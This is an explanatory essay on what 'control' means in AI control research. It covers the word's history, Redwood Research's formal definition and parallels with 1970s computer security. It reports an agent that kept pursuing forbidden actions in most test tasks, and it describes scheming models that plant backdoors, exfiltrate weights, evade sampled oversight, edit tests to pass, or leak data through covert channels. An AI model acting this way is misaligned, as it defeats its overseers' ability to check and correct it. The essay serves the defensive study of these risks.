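# What "control" means in AI control research, and how it differs from control in engineering

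## The word control and the research that uses it

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, even if those systems are trying to cause it. Researchers monitor what an AI system does, limit what it can access, and test these defences by having people play the part of a hostile system. The phrase "AI control" took on this narrow meaning in December 2023. By then, AI researchers had used "control" in a much wider sense for about a decade, and engineers, soldiers and accountants had used it in their own senses for far longer.

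An official at a transport or energy ministry who finds "AI control" in a briefing note may think of steering a machine, the way an autopilot holds an aircraft at its altitude. If she has worked with the armed forces, she may think of command. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a military definition of control as a commander's authority over some of the activities of subordinate organisations. She may also think of regulating an industry, as in arms control or export control, or of guarding against an adversary who already has access and may mean harm.

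Researchers who work on AI control use "control" to mean guarding against what a system might do. An official who takes the word to mean steering will ask how closely the system holds to its target. That question makes sense for an autopilot, but it doesn't address the worry that an AI system may be aiming at the wrong target on purpose.

### The counter-roll

The word "control" comes from medieval bookkeeping. A clerk recorded payments on a roll of parchment, and another official kept a duplicate, so that tampering with one roll could be detected by comparing it with the other. The duplicate was called a *contrarotulus*, Latin for "counter-roll", a word that appears often in British documents from 1220. The Oxford English Dictionary's 2015 revision of its entry for "control", reproduced in Languagehat's blog post *Counter-Roll*, defines the duplicate as a "record kept by one official as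 a check on another". The Anglo-Norman verb, which the dictionary dates to about 1310, meant to verify an account, originally against that duplicate. Within a century it also meant to oversee and regulate payments.

In English, the word then also came to mean to direct or command, and to restrain, neither of which involves comparing records. French did not settle on these meanings until the late nineteenth century, according to the dictionary, and may have borrowed them from English. French still uses the older sense of checking, as in the *contrôleur* who checks tickets on a train.

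The job title "controller" shows how one meaning gradually changed into the other. In a household manual of about 1450, quoted in the online historical dictionary WEHD, the controller writes up the total every day. The entry *Comptrollar* (1937) in the Dictionary of the Older Scottish Tongue, with quotations from 1492 onwards, has a single definition for both the keeper of a counter-roll and the household officer in charge of spending. By 1541 a controller could be anyone who directs or restrains. By 1867 the word could also refer to an object. A sailors' dictionary of that year lists an iron controller that stops one part of an anchor chain from riding over another. A cycling paper of 1886 praised a machine for its automatic steering controller.

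Edmund Burke, arguing in 1780 for the abolition of various royal offices, remarked that "a comptroller is hardly necessary where there is no treasurer". His remark depends on the older meaning of control, which is checking. Checking requires someone to check, in this case a person with access to the money who might take it. Control in the sense of directing can also apply to things without intentions, such as an anchor chain.

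Accountants and banks still use "control" in the sense of checking. One commenter at Languagehat describes working on a bank system called Sentinel, which the bank classes as "controls". It looks through transactions for signs that something bad has happened to them, such as a deletion that should never occur. Computer security also uses the plural "controls", and a security control is a single safeguard, such as a permission rule or an audit log.

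The old distinction between checking, restraining and directing is useful for comparing the two fields. Engineers nearly always use "control" to mean directing. AI control in the 2023 sense combines checking with restraint, and like the counter-roll, it starts from the possibility that the party with access is dishonest. The word's medieval history is not evidence of what AI researchers intend, because they took the term from their own recent literature.

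### Models, agents, alignment and scheming

That party is an AI model, a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Developers feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Because nobody writes its rules by hand, nobody can look up its aims in the code the way one can read the set temperature off a thermostat.

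An AI agent now means a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, command line or email account, to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay series on how to solve the alignment problem, sets a stricter test for the kind of agent that worries him. It must be able to search through possible plans, choose one by some criteria and carry it out, and this planning must drive its behaviour. A language model does not pass just by writing a decent business plan on request, because it may have chosen its words without predicting their effects.

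Alignment means making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A model can be openly misaligned, as when it plainly misunderstands its task. A model is scheming when it pursues aims its developers do not want while appearing to cooperate. For example, a model asked to repair a company's software might do so but also add a hidden way in for its own later use, and report only the repair. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* traces the term "scheming" to writing by Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and Carlsmith in 2023, and uses it more narrowly, for models that deliberately choose whatever actions give them the best chance of eventually seizing power. The wider definition is more useful here because a model could deceive its developers for aims much smaller than seizing power.

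### When control meant the whole problem

The word "control" entered discussions of intelligent machines through cybernetics, the study of communication and feedback in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Chin and colleagues trace much of the technical, military and managerial vocabulary of control to his 1948 account, which defines control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system towards a goal. By 1960 Wiener was warning that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this warning in an essay for OpenMind as an early statement of what he calls a failure of value alignment.

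Wiener's sentence has two conditions, that people cannot interfere and that the purpose is wrong. Changing either one reduces the danger. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used roughly that division in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on what he called "the control problem". *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a commentary on the chapter from Philosophical Disquisitions, describes the problem as how engineers who create a machine far cleverer than themselves can ensure that it behaves in a way consistent with human flourishing.

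Bostrom divided the possible answers into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do, so that it poses no threat whatever its goals are. The engineers might seal it in an isolated environment, arrange its surroundings so that it has an incentive to cooperate, make it less capable, or set tripwires that shut it down if it tries something dangerous. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals, and Bostrom described four ways to do this.

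Direct specification means writing the right rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But rules are vague. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a robot ordered to let no human come to harm, which might conclude that the safest course is to put everybody into an artificial coma. Domesticity means giving the AI modest goals, such as answering questions correctly from inside a box, but an AI with that goal could still have reason to acquire vast resources to be sure of its answers. Indirect normativity means giving the AI a procedure for working out what people would want on long reflection, instead of supplying the values directly. A slightly wrong procedure could be disastrous. Augmentation means taking a mind whose motives are already decent, most obviously a human one, and making it more intelligent. Any flaw in the original mind may grow along with its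 intelligence.

A summary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that either family has to be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the machine may hold an advantage that nobody can reverse. Bostrom thought capability control could only be a stopgap. He put both families under the heading of the control problem, so in his vocabulary a superintelligence with perfectly benign motives and no restraints would count as a solution to it.

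Russell used the word just as broadly in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). He proposes motivation selection rather than monitoring or confinement. In his approach, developers would build machines that remain uncertain about what people want, on the theory that an uncertain machine will defer to people and let them correct it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), published a few months later, called his subject the alignment problem, as did most of the field by then.

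### How alignment took over

The change of name to "alignment" took about four years. A commenter's chronology in the online discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the term to a November 2014 essay in which Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, adopted the phrase and shortened it. The name spread widely in 2018, when Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment research and a website called the Alignment Forum opened. Russell, meanwhile, moved away from the term, using "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and then "the problem of control".

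The chronology is one person's reconstruction, but it agrees with documents of the time. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's research agenda (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), already calls the problem "AI alignment". Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, switched later. The page for *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* shows that he still used the older name in February 2016, and he later renamed the blog AI Alignment.

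Part of the case against "control" was that it can sound adversarial. The wiki article *AI alignment* objects that "control problem" can suggest wrestling with a rocket already pointed in a bad direction, and it prefers a term for pointing the rocket properly while building it. It objects to "AI safety" for a similar reason: engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. The argument is as much about where the work should go as about vocabulary. It favours one of Bostrom's two families over the other, and the new name reflects that preference. In April 2020, according to the same chronology, Wikipedia's editors changed the term "motivation control" to "alignment".

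So "alignment" came to mean both the whole field and the half that deals with motives. The other half had no popular name, and "control" had fallen out of use.

### The reuse of the word in 2023

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, adopted the term. Shlegeris (2023) announced the group's paper, *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, on 13 December 2023. It aimed to find techniques that prevent catastrophe even if copies of an AI model work together to defeat them. Redwood Research's *AI Control* page describes the research direction, which now has a yearly conference, ControlConf.

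The adversarial tone of "control" had counted against the word, but it was now a reason to use it, because Redwood's researchers wanted to plan for AI systems that might work against their developers.

Bostrom's motivation selection corresponds roughly to alignment, and his capability control corresponds less closely to control. He was thinking about a superintelligence, and some of his methods work by making the machine less useful. Redwood's researchers wanted to keep the model useful. They report in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that their techniques made a model substantially safer in a simple programming setting without much loss of performance.

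The larger change was in what the word covers. In 2014 "control" meant a problem, and anything that solved the problem counted as control, including good motives. Since 2023 it has meant one particular solution, and good motives no longer count towards it. *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (Christiano, 2016) uses the word in an older sense. It ranks the three terms from broad to specific and puts control in the middle, defining it as getting AI systems to attempt the right thing and not pursue the wrong one. A model that pursues the wrong thing is not controlled by that definition, but it can be controlled in Redwood's sense if its attempts fail.

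In a textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes alignment, which tries to prevent a divergence between what people want and what the AI wants, from control, which deals with the consequences of a divergence after the fact. Here "after the fact" means after the aims have diverged. To be useful, a control measure still has to start working before the harm is done.

A company could therefore have an aligned model without controlling it in the 2023 sense, because nothing would stop the model if its aims were different, or it could have a thoroughly hostile model under control. Most organisations handle people with a mixture of the two approaches, and Carlsmith thinks AI developers should expect to do the same. He points out that societies hold down crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He calls these two approaches "option control" and "motivation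 control", so his use of "control" still covers both of Bostrom's families, years after Redwood narrowed the term.

Others also use the word broadly. *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”* describes frequent confusion over how close "loss of control" comes to "misalignment", and for its own purposes defines control as everything short of acting on the AI's own decision-making. Policy documents have mostly kept the broad sense too, in the phrase "loss of control", and few define the control that people would lose. Chin and colleagues found the same omission across the AI literature, including in work devoted to the subject. They propose defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a town whose courts are overwhelmed by AI-generated evidence has lost some control, even if no AI system involved has disobeyed anyone.

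## What it means for an AI model to be controlled in the security sense

Redwood Research defines control much more narrowly, and precisely enough to write as a formula. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* defines a set of safety techniques as having "the control property" when a model that may be scheming cannot find and carry out a way round them that has more than a small probability of causing an unacceptable outcome. Redwood Research's two examples of such an outcome are the model copying its own weights (the numbers adjusted during training) out of the company's servers and the model hacking the company's data centre.

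Nobody can check that claim until "small" and "unacceptable" are defined. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for developers to define them when arguing that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would name specific unacceptable outcomes, such as weights leaving the server, instead of vaguely promising that an AI won't cause a catastrophe. They would also state how long the deployment will run before it must be reassessed, and what probability of each outcome they will accept. The paper's example is 0.1%, and worse outcomes should get lower limits.

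With those details filled in, a deployment is controlled if, for every strategy that a model of a given capability could follow, the chance of a named unacceptable outcome stays below a set limit. In symbols:

P(H | s, D) < ε, for every s in S(c)

D is the deployment, which includes the model's tools and permissions, any monitors, and the people who review its work. H is the event that the named harm happens within the agreed period. A strategy, s, is a complete plan for what the model will do in any situation it meets, and S(c) is the set of strategies open to a model of capability c. The left-hand side is the chance of the harm if the model follows strategy s in deployment D, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that chance.

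Suppose a company lets a model repair its software for a month. The company wants to prevent the model's weights from leaving its servers during that month, and it sets a limit of 0.1% on the probability of this harm. The deployment is controlled if every strategy the model could use has less than a 0.1% chance of getting the weights out.

### What "every strategy" covers

The words "for every" mean that control depends only on the most successful strategy. If the company's safeguards defeat 999 strategies and fail against one, the deployment isn't controlled, because a scheming model would look for the one that works. In their account of control, Clymer and colleagues assume that some of the models and users pursue the best strategy available to them.

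The order of the choices also matters, because the company picks its safeguards first and those same safeguards must then hold against every strategy. A shop with one guard can stop a daytime thief or a night-time thief by scheduling the guard for that shift, but it cannot stop a thief who has seen the rota. If the shop tosses a coin every morning to decide the shift, the thief's chance of success falls to one half. The probability in the formula likewise comes from things the model cannot predict or determine, such as which of its actions a reviewer happens to read.

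The formula has to include capability because otherwise no password would count as protection. Typing the correct password is always a conceivable strategy, but a model with no way of learning the password could only do it by luck. S(c) therefore contains only the strategies a model could actually find and carry out, and it grows as models improve.

When several models work in the same deployment, s has to describe what all of them do together, since they may collude. Redwood Research recommends cautiously assuming that every model that could plausibly be scheming is. Developers usually exempt something from this assumption, however. In one arrangement that Clymer and colleagues describe, one model does the work and another, the watchdog, checks it. The developers assume that the worker is hostile and the watchdog is reliable, and they have to justify trusting the watchdog separately. They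 also have to show that nobody can steal the weights, because a thief could run the model without safeguards.

Redwood Research refines what counts as harm. It aims to prevent a scheming model from causing a catastrophe before anyone catches it, and it counts catching the model in the act as a success. It reasons that a company with proof of scheming would be far more likely to shut the model down until the company had a credible solution. This reasoning depends on how people react to the proof, which the formula does not cover.

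The formula also does not cover usefulness, since a model that nobody ever switches on satisfies it. Redwood Research acknowledges that developers will also care how much useful work they can get from a model that may be scheming, and that in practice they will want the exact probability of harm, not just a yes or no answer.

### How the claim differs from alignment

Developers who call their model aligned are claiming that they would approve of the strategy it actually follows. If they are right, the harm is unlikely even if other strategies in S(c) would easily cause it. Developers who call their deployment controlled are claiming that the harm would be unlikely whichever strategy in S(c) the model followed.

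If the company's model repairs software for a year without incident, the company learns only a little about the strategy the model is following, since a plan to behave well until a good opportunity comes along would produce the same record. The company learns almost nothing about what the model could have achieved by trying something else. To judge control, developers need to know what the model is able to do. Redwood Research regards this as an advantage, because developers can measure how well a model can get round safeguards without knowing how likely it is to try.

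Some authors relate alignment and control differently because they define control differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment with the developer's aims as sufficient but not necessary for control. In that paper, loss of control means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, so a perfectly aligned system counts as under control. The same system might not count as controlled under the formula, because good aims do not lower the chance that some other strategy would succeed.

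Uuk and colleagues also caution that whether safety measures can control a misaligned system depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers disagree about whether any measures could be enough for highly capable systems.

Redwood Research calls a model "uncontrollable" when it is too capable for control measures to work. Such a model could still be safe if it is aligned.

### A worked example

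The two approaches reduce different parts of the same risk:

chance of disaster through scheming = chance that the model schemes × chance that a schemer causes disaster

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of scheming, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it does. The overall chance of a disaster from scheming is then 1%. The table shows how this changes if safeguards cut a scheming model's chance of causing a disaster to 1%, if alignment work cuts the chance of scheming to 1%, and if developers achieve both.

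| | Model schemes | A schemer causes disaster | Disaster through scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Safeguards | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Alignment work | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

These figures are invented, so they are not a reason to prefer safeguards to alignment work. The example assumes that safeguards reduce the risk twentyfold and that alignment work reduces it fivefold, which makes a hundredfold reduction when both are used.

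The formula for control bounds the chance that a scheming model causes disaster. Such a model has to follow some strategy in S(c), so its chance of causing the named harm must be below ε, and is lower still if it chooses a less effective strategy. The formula doesn't cover disasters that models cause without scheming.

### When multiplying the gains misleads

Multiplying the two chances is valid if the 20% is the chance of disaster *given that* the model schemes. But it is a mistake to assume that work to reduce one chance leaves the other unchanged.

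Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They suggest that developers may want to avoid using a monitor's outputs to train the model being monitored, because the model could learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists this kind of training as something that can make monitors less reliable.

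Suppose the company already has good safeguards, so that the chance of scheming is 5% and the chance that a schemer succeeds is 1%. It then trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor flags. The chance of scheming falls to 2%, but any remaining schemers are ones the monitor cannot detect, and their chance of success rises to 10%. The overall risk rises fourfold, from 0.05% to 0.2%, even though scheming is rarer.

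The two chances can also rise together because both depend on how capable the model is. Suppose developers think their next model is equally likely to be modest or strong. A modest model has a 1% chance of scheming and, if it schemes, a 1% chance of succeeding. For a strong model, the figures are 9% and 39%. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 20%, gives 1%, as before. Multiplying within each case and then averaging the results gives almost 1.8%, because the model that is more likely to scheme is also more likely to succeed if it does.

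The safeguards may share a flaw with the model, especially if they are AI models themselves. Clymer and colleagues compare the problem to a car with independent brakes on each wheel, which can still stop if one brake fails. If a disaster requires three models to all misbehave, each misbehaves one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in a million. If one flaw in training makes all three misbehave together, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. Learning that the working model is scheming would then also be a reason to distrust its monitors.

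Redwood Research considers whether better oversight might make scheming itself slightly less likely, but calls the arguments for this pretty weak.

Even without any such link, the estimate of what a schemer could do may be wrong. Redwood Research thinks that if its tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real figure is probably 5% to 20%, because the tests can fail. In the worked example, that would raise the 0.05% for safeguards alone to between 0.25% and 1%, and at 1% the safeguards would not have reduced the risk at all.

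### Reliability, misuse and capability limits

Shah and colleagues classify AI risks partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In what they call misalignment, the AI is the adversary. Their first line of defence is to train the model to have the right aims, and control is the second. They also describe mistakes, which involve no adversary, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

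Preventing mistakes is the business of reliability, and ordinary testing does a lot of the work. A reliability engineer wants to know how often a system fails in the conditions it is likely to meet. If a fault shows up on one input in a million, she may reasonably accept it. Someone assessing control has to consider whether a model could find that input and use it deliberately. (Control theory has its own way of handling disturbances that nobody intends.)

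In misuse, the adversary is the user. A hacker might ask a model to help attack a power station, and the danger is that the model complies. Safeguards against misuse resemble control measures because both have to withstand an adversary trying to defeat them. Clymer and colleagues treat hostile users and hostile models together in their control arguments. Redwood Research thinks control methods could also be applied to catastrophic misuse but expects there to be easier ways to deal with it.

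Limiting a model's capabilities is one way to control it. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith explains that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. If developers remove a model's knowledge of hacking, they shrink S(c), the set of strategies in the formula. If they cut off its internet access, they change D, which lowers the chance that the remaining strategies succeed. But Carlsmith points out that developers can limit capabilities only to a degree, since a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at every kind of thinking.

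### Oversight and shutdown

Oversight is only one part of a model's environment. Carlsmith compares it to the guards in a prison, as opposed to the bars. Redwood Research says people often mistakenly think control is just robust oversight, and objects that if good oversight is slow and expensive, developers can apply it to only some of a model's actions. Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of the actions and catch every bad one they check. A model that needs only three bad actions to succeed still has a 73% chance that reviewers check none of the three. The developers might do better to leave the oversight as it is and remove one of the model's permissions, or to use a weaker model for that kind of work.

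The power to shut a model down is a separate matter. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety needs "controllability", meaning that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a system while it is running. They gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit safety condition. The agent continued with the forbidden action in 63% of them. Two sets of add-on safeguards reduced this only to 58% and 59%. The agent often acknowledged a restriction and then kept working towards the forbidden goal.

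Those results show that the agent often failed to yield, but not how much damage it could have done at worst. A model in a sealed computer might ignore every order to stop and still be controlled, because it cannot reach anything that matters. A model that stops immediately when told to might still be uncontrolled, because it can finish copying its weights before anyone notices a reason to give the order.

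### Four hard cases

The first case is an agent that means well but is careless. *Subtypes of Control in AI Alignment* (Kind, 2025) starts from the usual definition, in which the AI is actively trying to cause harm, and then subdivides control by who is harmed and whether the harm is intentional. The formula does not need this distinction because it does not refer to intent. Whatever the careless agent does is one of the strategies in S(c), so if the deployment is controlled, the chance that the agent accidentally causes the named harm is also below the limit. This protection covers only the named harm. If the company has named the escape of the model's weights and the agent accidentally deletes a customer database, the deletion is a reliability failure rather than a control failure.

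Carelessness can even be more dangerous than stealth. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports a simulation in which an honest agent failed 0.98% of the time on average, a stealthy one 4.47% and a careless one 6.82%. The simulation also measured how many access arrangements kept catastrophic failures to 1% or less while at least 75% of tasks succeeded. With the honest agent 90% of them did, compared with 40% for the careless agent and 35% for the stealthy one. The stealthy agent was slightly harder to make safe by that standard, but it failed less often on average than the careless one. A scheming model could do at least as much damage as a careless one by behaving the same way, so a developer who tested only the stealthy agent would have underestimated the worst-case failure rate.

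A model too weak to do harm is controlled in any deployment, even one with no safeguards. Calling it controlled is therefore not very informative, and Clymer and colleagues give the argument its own name, inability. Developers who make this argument must show that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Redwood Research describes tests for dangerous capabilities as a special case of control tests, in which the developer uses no safeguards. The argument can become invalid even if the model's weights stay the same, because new software tools built around a model can make it more capable. Shah and colleagues said in 2025 that the argument might soon stop applying.

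Being too weak to scheme is different from being controlled. Redwood Research was confident that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was not scheming, but accepted that GPT-4 might make errors or that another model might trick it.

A model that behaves only because it expects to be caught is harder to classify, because safeguards really are the reason for its good behaviour. Clymer and colleagues compare it to a driver who would like to speed but is afraid of the fine. If p is the chance of being caught, and v is how much the model values each result, they expect it to behave when

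v(behaving) > (1 − p) × v(succeeding) + p × v(being caught)

They describe a model whose only goal is to maximize a score between 0 and 1. It gets 0.9 for ordinary behaviour, somewhat more for completing its task, and 0 if anyone catches it attempting something unacceptable. Since a successful attempt can earn at most 1, any chance of being caught above 10% is enough to deter it. If the chance is 15%, the model behaves, but an attempt would succeed 85% of the time. That deployment is far from controlled, because its safety depends on the model's preferences. A model that put more weight on success, or less on punishment, would make the attempt.

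Clymer and colleagues therefore class deterrence as a kind of trustworthiness, and say that a control argument requires the chance of being caught to be close to 1. Carlsmith, by contrast, counts rewards for cooperation as a way of controlling an AI's options, because they improve its options for behaving well. Under the formula, a reward adds nothing to control, because it leaves the model just as able to cause harm.

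Finally, an outsider may hijack a model that has no bad aims of its own. The outsider usually plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The worked example leaves hijacking out because it isn't scheming, so a developer would have to add it as a separate risk. It isn't quite misuse either, because the user may be among the victims.

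The formula covers a hijacked model only if c includes whatever the outsider contributes. A model working alone may be unable to learn a password, but an outsider who has bought the password can put it in the email that hijacks the model. Safeguards that would stop any attack the model could devise alone may then fail. Hijacking also undermines the assumption that some parts of the deployment can be trusted. Developers may trust a monitoring model because it is too weak to scheme, but that weakness does not make it harder for an outsider to hijack.

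## What the idea takes from computer security

AI control researchers divide a deployment into parts they trust and parts they don't, and judge it by how well it withstands the best strategy available to an adversary who is already inside. Computer security researchers took much the same approach by the early 1970s, when many users had begun to share large computers.

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on one machine at the same time, because running separate machines was expensive. Until then it had mostly kept outsiders away from its computers and cleared everyone inside to the highest level. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. Keeping outsiders away doesn't stop what Anderson calls a malicious user, who has legitimate access and writes programs to reach data he isn't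 cleared to see. The machines offered little protection either, because their designers had assumed that any apparent violation would be an accident. Their controls could contain accidents and errors but not attacks.

### A table of permissions

The panel wanted to limit each program to the data and other programs that its user was allowed to access. Anderson lists these permissions in an access matrix, a table he credits to G. S. Graham and P. J. Denning. The table has a row for each subject, meaning a user or program, and a column for each object that a subject might act on. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object.

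Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The company keeps its code in a repository, and programmers call the official version the main branch. Anyone who wants to change the code writes a proposal, and merging the proposal makes it part of the main branch. The company wants the agent to read the code and propose changes, but not to merge them. It might use this matrix, in which a dash means no access:

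| | Main branch | Proposals | Approvals | Permission settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | read | read, write | read | – |
| Human reviewer | read | read | read, write | – |
| Merge program | read, write | read | read | – |
| Administrator | read | read | read | read, write |

Only the merge program can write to the main branch, and the company has set it to merge only proposals the reviewer has approved.

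Anything the matrix does not explicitly allow is forbidden, so when the company adds a file of passwords to its systems, the agent can't read it until somebody gives it permission. Saltzer and Schroeder call this rule fail-safe defaults in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. If someone forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user soon complains, but if access were allowed by default, probably nobody would notice a forgotten restriction.

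The agent's row alone does not show everything the agent could end up doing. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. The answer depends on whether he has access now, but also on whether he could change the list of people who have access, or change who is allowed to change that list, and so on. The coding agent cannot edit the permission settings, but an administrator can, so the company's protection also depends on what might lead an administrator to edit them.

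### The reference monitor

A matrix is only a record of what the company wants, and something has to enforce it. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with the list of what that program may do. The hardware and software that do the checking have to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with them.
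- They check every attempt, without exception.
- They are small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why a commercial machine of the time, Honeywell's HIS 635, was not secure. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to ask the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Anderson says the operating system was in effect an extension of whichever user it was working for. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have helped, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse completely. Test attackers had also broken into it several times.

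The company could make the same mistake with its merge program. Suppose the merge program tests each proposal by running the proposed code. If that code runs with the merge program's permissions, it can write to the main branch. The agent's row in the matrix still doesn't allow the agent to do this, but the agent wrote the code, so the agent has effectively gained the permission. The company could avoid this by running the tests on a separate machine that has no access to the main branch.

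A program that looks up permissions in a table can be small enough to meet all three requirements. A language model that monitors another model cannot meet them all, because nobody can completely analyse its billions of parameters. It may still catch a lot of bad behaviour, but developers have to estimate how often it fails rather than verify that it works.

Anderson also noted that the reference monitor depends on other measures to identify users reliably, guard the building and protect the communication lines.

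### Least privilege, complete mediation and separation of privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no complete method for building a large system without security flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious. One is fail-safe defaults, and three others have become especially important for AI agents.

Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. This is close to Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every attempt, but Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be suspicious of any system that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Suppose the reviewer approves a proposal on Monday and the agent edits it on Tuesday. If the merge program records only that the proposal was approved, it will merge code that no reviewer has read. The approval should therefore apply to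 one exact version, and the merge program should confirm just before merging that the code matches that version.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the privileges their job requires. If the agent is fixing the company's payment page, it doesn't need to read the code for the payroll system. Removing that access limits the damage the agent can do, whether through malice or by mistake. It also means that if payroll code leaks, investigators have fewer suspects. But the agent must keep the privileges its job requires, so an agent allowed to write proposals can still write bad ones.

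Separation of privilege means that a sensitive action needs two keys, which different people or programs can hold, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to trigger it. The usual examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Organisations apply the same idea to their staff as separation of duties. The company could require both the reviewer's approval and a pass in an automatic test. If a harmful proposal gets past each check one time in ten, it gets past both one time in a hundred, provided that the two fail independently. If the agent is allowed to edit the test, it can ensure that its proposal passes, and the chance rises back to one in ten.

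Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles worked best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so that a design which breaks one deserves careful review.

### The confinement problem

The matrix restricts what the agent can read, but not what it does with the information afterwards. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer has wrong answers as evidence if the program does its job badly, but will generally see no sign if it secretly passes the data to its owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

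Lampson wanted a solution that would work for any program, and he accepted that some useful programs would stop working under confinement. He describes confinement as a constraint that someone can impose on a program when it runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program". Similarly, whether an AI model is controlled depends on how it is deployed.

Lampson lists ways for a program to leak data. The program could save the data until its owner next uses it, write the data to a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. Lampson uses the term "storage channel" for a place where one program can leave data for another. A program could also hide data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. The bill is a legitimate channel because it is meant to communicate information, though not the hidden data. Or the program could vary how heavily it uses the computer, so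 that another program running at the same time could read the changes in speed as a code. Lampson calls this a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information at all.

Lampson thought that fairly simple techniques would prevent leaks through storage once designers had found all of it. He proposed that the customer work out in advance what the bill should contain. For covert channels, the operating system could slow the program down or generate meaningless activity to mask its signals. That might take a lot of computing resources, so a customer who accepts some leakage could instead limit how much information gets out.

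Such a limit protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, and the company can limit total leakage to 1,000 bytes per second. Stealing the weights would take almost 32 years, while stealing a 32-byte encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds.

In the coding example, the proposals are a legitimate channel. The agent can put what it reads on the main branch into a proposal, so anyone who can read its proposals may learn things that the matrix would not let them read directly. The company can look for such leaks, but Lampson warned that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

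### When the program can reason

Security researchers in the 1970s already assumed an intelligent adversary. Anderson's malicious user could write any program he liked, and Lampson's untrustworthy program had an owner waiting for the data. But that adversary was a person, who had to plan the attack and put it into a program. An AI agent can plan while it runs, trying something, seeing how its surroundings respond and trying something else, without anyone having to rewrite it.

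If the permission checker meets Anderson's three requirements and nobody changes the settings, an agent with no permission to write to the main branch can't write to it directly, however clever it is. But a more intelligent agent is more likely to find a place where the requirements do not hold. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, advises developers to build security controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit obscure mistakes in the settings, whereas a company might reasonably hope that an ordinary program will never stumble on one. The guidance is voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the closed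 environments in which developers test models.

Some of Lampson's remedies also stop working. If the company could calculate the agent's proposals in advance, as a customer can calculate a bill, it wouldn't need the agent. Lampson also said a confined program must keep no memory between runs. The company could erase the agent's notes after each job, but the agent's merged code would stay in the repository, where later copies of the agent could read it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using computing environments only once where possible and limiting agents to the communication channels that developers intend them to use. Both measures reduce the problem, but the repository still has to keep changes to be useful.

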